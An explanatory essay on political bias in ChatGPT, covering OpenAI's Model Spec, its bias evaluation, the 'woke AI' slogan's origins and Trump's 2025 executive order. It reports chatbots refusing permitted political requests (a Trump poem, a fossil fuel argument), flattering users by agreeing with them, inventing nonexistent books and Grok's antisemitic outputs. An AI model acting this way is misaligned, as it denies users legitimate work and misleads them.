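OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that it was "working to share" aggregated demographic information about its reviewers, because they were another possible source of bias. It does not appear to have published these figures for ChatGPT's reviewers since. Data on age, sex and nationality would not have shown how the reviewers voted, but it would have given outsiders some way to check the reviewers, the part of the process that most worried Altman.

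The company did more about customisation. In July 2023 it introduced custom instructions, which users write once and ChatGPT applies to every new conversation. A user can, for example, ask it to argue from a conservative point of view. Altman had described a more ambitious version that January, in which users would write "a few pages" about their values and get an AI that behaved accordingly. OpenAI later added settings for tone, warmth and the use of emoji.

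OpenAI set the limits of customisation in the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. The *Model Spec* (2025) includes a "chain of command" for reconciling conflicting instructions. *Model Release Notes* (2026) gives the order OpenAI adopted in September 2025: root rules, which nobody can override, then system, developer and user instructions, and finally guidelines. Users can therefore override guidelines.

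Customisation does not resolve complaints about defaults, though, because people who never change the settings still get the default answers. It also risks creating what OpenAI called, in the February post, "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs".

In May 2023, OpenAI announced ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI should follow. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes later pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The company said these studies had led to some changes but did not yet reflect broad perspectives. In September 2025 it revised parts of the Model Spec after another round of public comment, which it called Collective Alignment. This is the closest OpenAI has come to the "open, and democratic discussion" that Hochman asked for, but the company still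 chooses which suggestions to adopt. Boucher had already pointed out in 2023 that OpenAI was offering the public influence and not ownership.

### Fairer defaults

The Model Spec was also OpenAI's main step towards fairer defaults. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the first draft on 8 May 2024. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quoted a rule from the February 2025 version, "Assume an objective point of view", and reported that OpenAI now wanted ChatGPT to engage with more controversial subjects. In August 2026, OpenAI revised the document again to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, a problem that Hochman's request for a story about Trump losing through voter fraud had raised three and a half years earlier.

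Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* welcomed the first draft because it would help people tell whether odd behaviour was intended or a side effect. OpenAI also keeps a public log of changes to the document, so a critic can now check whether a rule is older than a complaint, which was difficult in the fossil fuel example. But a written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) compared models' behaviour with their developers' published rules and found gaps.

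OpenAI published its own measurements in October 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It looked for five faults:

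- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side of a question
- refusing a political request without a valid reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Unjustified refusals, the main complaint of early 2023, were rare. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and liberal ones reduced the models' objectivity more than conservative ones did. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias.

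That last figure covers every response, including recipes and computer code, so the rate of bias in political answers could be much higher. If one response in a thousand dealt with politics, for instance, an overall rate of 0.01 per cent would be compatible with bias in one political answer out of ten. OpenAI acknowledged that the figure partly reflects how seldom people ask politically slanted questions, but it did not publish a rate for political answers alone.

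Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, criticised the design of the test. OpenAI had not made clear who wrote the questions, and it had used one of its own models as the judge. None of the five faults the test looked for concerns whether an answer is accurate. Edwards thought the test mostly measured whether ChatGPT behaved like an opinionated person, especially one who flatters the user by agreeing. He traced this habit to the ratings, noting that OpenAI had acknowledged that people tend to prefer answers that match their political views. His criticism is fair, although the critics of 2023 would have recognised one-sided coverage and unjustified refusals as forms of bias.

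The liberal and conservative questions are also not exact counterparts. On immigration, the charged liberal question asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization", while the charged conservative one asks why it does not use the military to make the border safer. The stronger effect of the liberal questions may therefore come partly from how OpenAI worded them. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, uses a method closer to Hochman's, comparing a model's answers to requests on the same topic from opposing political sides.

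An outside study from 2025 suggests that the complaint persisted. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors showed people chatbots' answers on contentious topics, and both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in them (Harrison, 2025). The study appeared before GPT-5. OpenAI's evaluation did not include the ChatGPT of February 2023, so it cannot show how far the defaults have moved since Altman promised to make them more neutral.

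## How "woke AI" became a slogan

Elon Musk made the slogan's central argument before most of the complaints about ChatGPT had appeared. Musk, who had just bought Twitter, cofounded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In December 2022 OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, complained on Twitter that people coaxed the company's tools into giving racist and sexist answers and then took offence at them. Musk replied on 16 December that training AI "to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly". Prakash (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’*, read this as opposition to any filter that would clean up ChatGPT's answers. So Musk was attacking a remedy for offensive answers and had not yet pointed to a false one.

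He soon repeated the argument under Alex Epstein's screenshot of the fossil fuel refusal. "There is great danger in training an AI to lie," he wrote, as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Why ‘Woke’ Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields*.

### The bomb and the slur

Musk next criticised a moral judgement by ChatGPT. On 5 February 2023 Aaron Sibarium, a reporter for the conservative Washington Free Beacon, posted an exchange with ChatGPT about a nuclear bomb that someone could stop only by uttering a racial slur. *Elon Musk finds it 'concerning'* (Villarreal, 2023) quotes ChatGPT's reply that it is "never morally acceptable to utter a racial slur", even in a hypothetical case. Sibarium commented that ChatGPT would not permit a slur even to save millions of people. Another Twitter user, Liv Boeree, wrote that the exchange summed up what people mean by "woke institutional capture". Musk commented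 "Concerning" the next day.

Many people found this funny. Vice mocked conservatives for their outrage at "an imaginary scenario", and Villarreal suggested that OpenAI might not want its name on a chatbot that spouts slurs. That is a good reason for ChatGPT not to print a slur, but Sibarium had only asked whether saying one would be acceptable, and ChatGPT could have said yes without printing it. The conservative commentator Ben Shapiro defended the test, arguing that it is bad to put avoiding a slur above saving millions of people.

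Shapiro was right about the answer, but it is poor evidence that ChatGPT had absorbed progressive ethics, because hardly any moral view, progressive ones included, holds that saying an offensive word is worse than letting millions of people die. More likely, its training had discouraged any approval of slurs so consistently that it made no exceptions. Political slant could still have affected which taboos it treated this way. Testing for that would require asking the same question about other offensive acts, such as burning an American flag or mocking Christianity, which Sibarium's test did not include.

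Zeeshan Aleem of MSNBC objected that ChatGPT is incapable of moral reasoning, so its answer revealed no ethical outlook. *MSNBC denies ChatGPT's wokeness*, a reply on the conservative site Hot Air, agreed that the chatbot holds no opinions but attributed the bias to the people who had chosen the training text and, above all, those who had graded the answers. The distinction is sound, because a chatbot's writing, like a textbook's, can lean one way without the chatbot believing anything. But Hot Air's only evidence about those people was the chatbot's answers.

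The test still came up in 2025, when the White House executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* adopted the slogan and cited an AI model's assertion that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

### Rufo, the Washington Post and Musk's rival lab

Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist, used the phrase to attack the government. He had led campaigns against critical race theory, an academic approach that treats racism as built into laws and institutions. On 16 February 2023, the day OpenAI published its explanation, President Biden signed an order on racial equity. The order directed federal agencies to use AI in a way that "advances equity" and to guard against algorithmic discrimination, unfair treatment by automated systems on grounds such as race. Rufo told his half-million Twitter followers that this was "a special mandate for woke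 AI".

This was an exaggeration. The order covered the AI that federal agencies designed, bought and used, and it set no rules for what ChatGPT told the public. Still, the federal government is a large customer, so its preferences can influence what companies build. The Trump administration later relied on this buying power too.

*The right's new culture-war target* (Tiku and Oremus, 2023), a Washington Post report published that month, opened with Rufo's tweet. According to passages quoted in Flux, an online magazine, the phrase had been "ricocheting around right-wing social media since December". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm had invested in Musk's Twitter, complained of "censorship pressure" on AI. Andrew Torba, who ran Gab, a social network known for hate speech and white nationalism, said people needed to know who was building AI and "what their worldviews and values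 are".

The slogan made it easy to present these men's different complaints as a single cause. Rufo was fighting a federal policy, Torba distrusted the people who built the systems, and Andreessen objected to restrictions on AI more broadly. In an essay of almost 7,000 words that June, Andreessen attacked the case for guardrails and accused the "thought police" of holding AI back, Fortune (2023) reported.

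Musk was planning a competitor. At the end of February, The Information, a technology news site, reported that he was talking to researchers about a new lab, and he tweeted about "BasedAI". "Based" is slang for saying what you think without caring who objects, and Musk used it as the opposite of woke. But Igor Babuschkin, the researcher he had reportedly chosen to lead the work, said in remarks that Fortune repeated that the goal was to improve "the reasoning abilities and the factualness" of language models, not to build one with fewer restrictions.

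Musk's use of "based" had little to do with facts. *'Based AI'* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that about a week earlier he had praised Microsoft's Bing chatbot for comparing an Associated Press reporter to Adolf Hitler. In April he told Tucker Carlson of Fox News that he would build "TruthGPT", and in July he announced his company xAI, which released the chatbot Grok in November. In the summer of 2023, Florida governor Ron DeSantis made the complaint about woke AI part of his campaign for the Republican presidential nomination.

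### The claims inside the slogan

By then, "woke AI" covered four claims that need different kinds of evidence. One screenshot could seem to support them all.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers lean left | Its support for higher taxes on the wealthy | Answers on many topics chosen in advance, under several wordings and in ordinary use |
| Its refusals are uneven | A poem for Biden and none for Trump | Paired prompts, repeated many times, with every result reported |
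| OpenAI's staff intended this | Pedro Domingos's charge that OpenAI "deliberately retrained" it | Guidelines, ratings or testimony showing that staff asked for the lean or knowingly kept it |
| OpenAI is teaching it to lie | Musk's replies to Altman and Epstein | Factual questions that the model answers correctly before fine-tuning and falsely afterwards |

Critics often assumed that a chatbot leaned left because its maker wanted it to. Musk's and Torba's own products suggest that a company can end up with a left-leaning chatbot it did not want. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a 2026 Washington Post investigation that tested Musk's Grok and Arya, the chatbot from Torba's Gab. Both skewed left more often than not, though their makers had positioned them as conservative alternatives.

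The same investigation also lends the critics some support. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of cases, whereas Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 per cent. If one company can largely avoid the problem, a competitor that leaves it in place for years looks more responsible for it, even if nobody there planned it. This comparison is relevant to OpenAI's conduct since 2023, not to what its staff intended when they launched ChatGPT.

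### Whether "woke" means lying

Musk's equation of "woke" with lying is persuasive when a company trains a model to deny a fact. Among the answers Hochman collected, the vaccine refusal comes closest to this, but nobody has shown that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to call side effects misinformation.

Google provided a stronger example a year later, in February 2024, when a user asked its new image generator for American Founding Fathers and got portraits of Black, Asian and Native American men. WCCB Charlotte's *Trump’s order to block ‘woke’ AI in government* reports that Google said it had overcompensated for the tendency of such systems to favour lighter-skinned people. Andreessen called the result "100% intentional", and said that large teams at these companies write such policies down. Google had certainly meant to vary the people in its pictures, but it is much less plausible that it wanted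 to falsify history, and it withdrew the tool to fix it. Still, pictures can misinform as badly as text, and Google's effort to promote diversity had produced plain errors of fact.

Equating "woke" with lying doesn't fit most of the examples from early 2023. A chatbot that praises Biden but won't praise Trump is unfair, but it hasn't denied any fact. The answer about the bomb was a bad moral judgement. Someone who believes in moral truths might call it false, but a false answer is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. Even the fossil fuel refusal, which prompted Musk to write about lying, was a refusal to argue one side.

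Training a model to be accurate might even push it to the left. Levin, building on a suggestion by Rozado, argued that such a model learns to favour academic and journalistic institutions because they are right more often than the average anti-establishment blogger. It may then pick up their relatively liberal outlook too. If so, some of what Musk called lying was a side effect of the factual accuracy that Babuschkin wanted to improve.

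ChatGPT did make things up, often with no political slant. Hot Air's writer asked it for five books about children who remember past lives, and the first two it listed did not exist. When he pointed this out, ChatGPT apologised and listed real ones.

In July 2023, while introducing xAI, Musk made his argument more carefully, saying that the danger was in training an AI to be politically correct, and so not to say what it "thinks is true". This covers evasion, such as refusing to answer a factual question, as well as false statements. But it assumes that the model has a settled view for the training to suppress. A model fresh from pre-training has learned from both encyclopedias and neo-Nazi message boards, and can continue either kind of text. Even with the finished ChatGPT, it is hard to say which view it "thinks" is true, since in June it told Levin that women should have the right to abortion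 and, seconds later, that fetuses should have the right to life.

Musk's version is easier to apply to facts. If a model gives the same correct answer under many wordings before fine-tuning and avoids or contradicts it afterwards, "trained not to say what it thinks is true" is a reasonable description. However, removing restraints does not guarantee truth. The Spokesman-Review described Musk's Grok in July 2025 as "erratic and unpredictable", with lapses into a far-right persona and antisemitic language. Andreessen kept to the original wording. In December 2024, Hot Air quoted him crediting "Elon's argument" and warning of a world controlled by an AI "programmed to lie".

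### Pressure on the referees

Jamison Foser, who had helped create the progressive watchdog Media Matters for America, thought the complaints were insincere. Writing in Flux on the day of the Post's report, he called them "ref-working", which means shouting at a referee to get a better decision next time. He compared them with the campaign against Facebook in 2016, when the technology site Gizmodo reported a claim that the company's staff kept conservative stories out of its list of trending news. Facebook's own inquiry found no systematic bias, but the company still courted conservative leaders and later dismissed the contractors who edited the list. Within days of the dismissals, its software was promoting a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly.

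Foser's best evidence concerns Rufo, who boasted on Twitter in 2021 that he had "frozen" the brand of critical race theory and said he would put "all of the various cultural insanities" under that name until the public turned against it. The label "woke AI" grouped separate grievances in much the same way. Rufo also knew that such campaigns could work. The Bulwark's *Chris Rufo’s Dreams of an Anti-Woke Revolution* credits his reports on diversity training with prompting Trump's September 2020 executive order halting such training at federal agencies.

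However, a complaint meant to put pressure on a company can still be accurate. Rufo's motives have no bearing on whether ChatGPT refused the Trump poem, and Brookings, which had no part in his campaign, got the same refusal. OpenAI's promise to fix such problems doesn't show that it was giving in either, because it had already instructed reviewers in its guidelines not to favour a political side. Foser's theory would be more convincing if OpenAI had gone beyond equal treatment and favoured conservatives, as he believed Facebook had.

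His criticism of the Post's reporting was better supported. The Post reported that OpenAI had accepted that concerns about "politically biased" answers were valid, but it did not mention the other kinds of answer that the company's statement covered, so a general admission sounded like a concession to conservatives.

Foser's response to the slur test was "So what?" Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation told Guynn that the attempts to make ChatGPT say something offensive were "very playful", but asked what would happen if chatbots replaced Google and Wikipedia as the place where people look things up. Foser could hardly dismiss that concern, since he thought AI products might "reshape civilization". Denton's concern is a good reason to care about slanted answers on abortion or gun control, but a weak reason to care about poems or imaginary bombs. It also weakens some of Hochman's complaints,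 because a replacement for an encyclopedia ought to be careful with false claims about elections and vaccines.

Other critics objected to the word itself. Tanya Goodin, an AI ethicist, told The Daily Beast that calling ChatGPT "woke" was "pretty harmful" because it suggests sentience. Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist, said that any bias in the training text favours "the prevailing culture of the present day", because far fewer digital documents survive from earlier decades. This may explain why ChatGPT did not express the attitudes of the 1950s. But online writing is a poor sample of public opinion, and the age of the text does not explain why the chatbot disagreed with most living Americans about gender, as the Pew survey showed it did.

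The American Mind, a conservative journal of the Claremont Institute, published Levin's objections in July 2023. He granted that ChatGPT's early lean to the left was "almost uncontroversially true" but found "woke" "too subjective to be illuminating". He reported that by June ChatGPT would write warmly about Trump and even grudgingly list reasons why climate change might be a hoax. He judged the remaining skew "very mild".

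Part of Levin's argument that ChatGPT was not deliberately biased is weak. He wrote that most of the people who tested its answers were Kenyan workers, earning as little as $1.32 an hour, who could not have taught it feminist theory even if they had wanted to. But those workers labelled abusive text so that OpenAI could build a filter. Ranking ChatGPT's answers was a separate job. Levin's practical advice holds up better. He wanted companies to define "toxicity" openly and to keep their filters from affecting ordinary political subjects. He also thought a culture war over "woke AI" would make the necessary compromises harder.

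### The slogan in federal policy

Trump signed the order against "woke AI" on 23 July 2025. His adviser David Sacks wrote that when colleagues asked him how to define "woke", he told them "there's only one person to call: Chris Rufo". The order uses the word only in its title. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and whose developers have not intentionally built in partisan judgements, unless users ask for those judgements or can readily see them. It therefore treats untruth and bias as separate faults, whereas Musk had equated them. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. That memo lapses in December 2027 unless the White House budget office extends it. The order is still in force, but agencies apply it differently. *GSA issued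 an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration dropped the ban on ideological judgements from its standard clause, effective 19 October 2026, and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a Pentagon memo, dated the next day, that calls compliance with the White House's directives mandatory.
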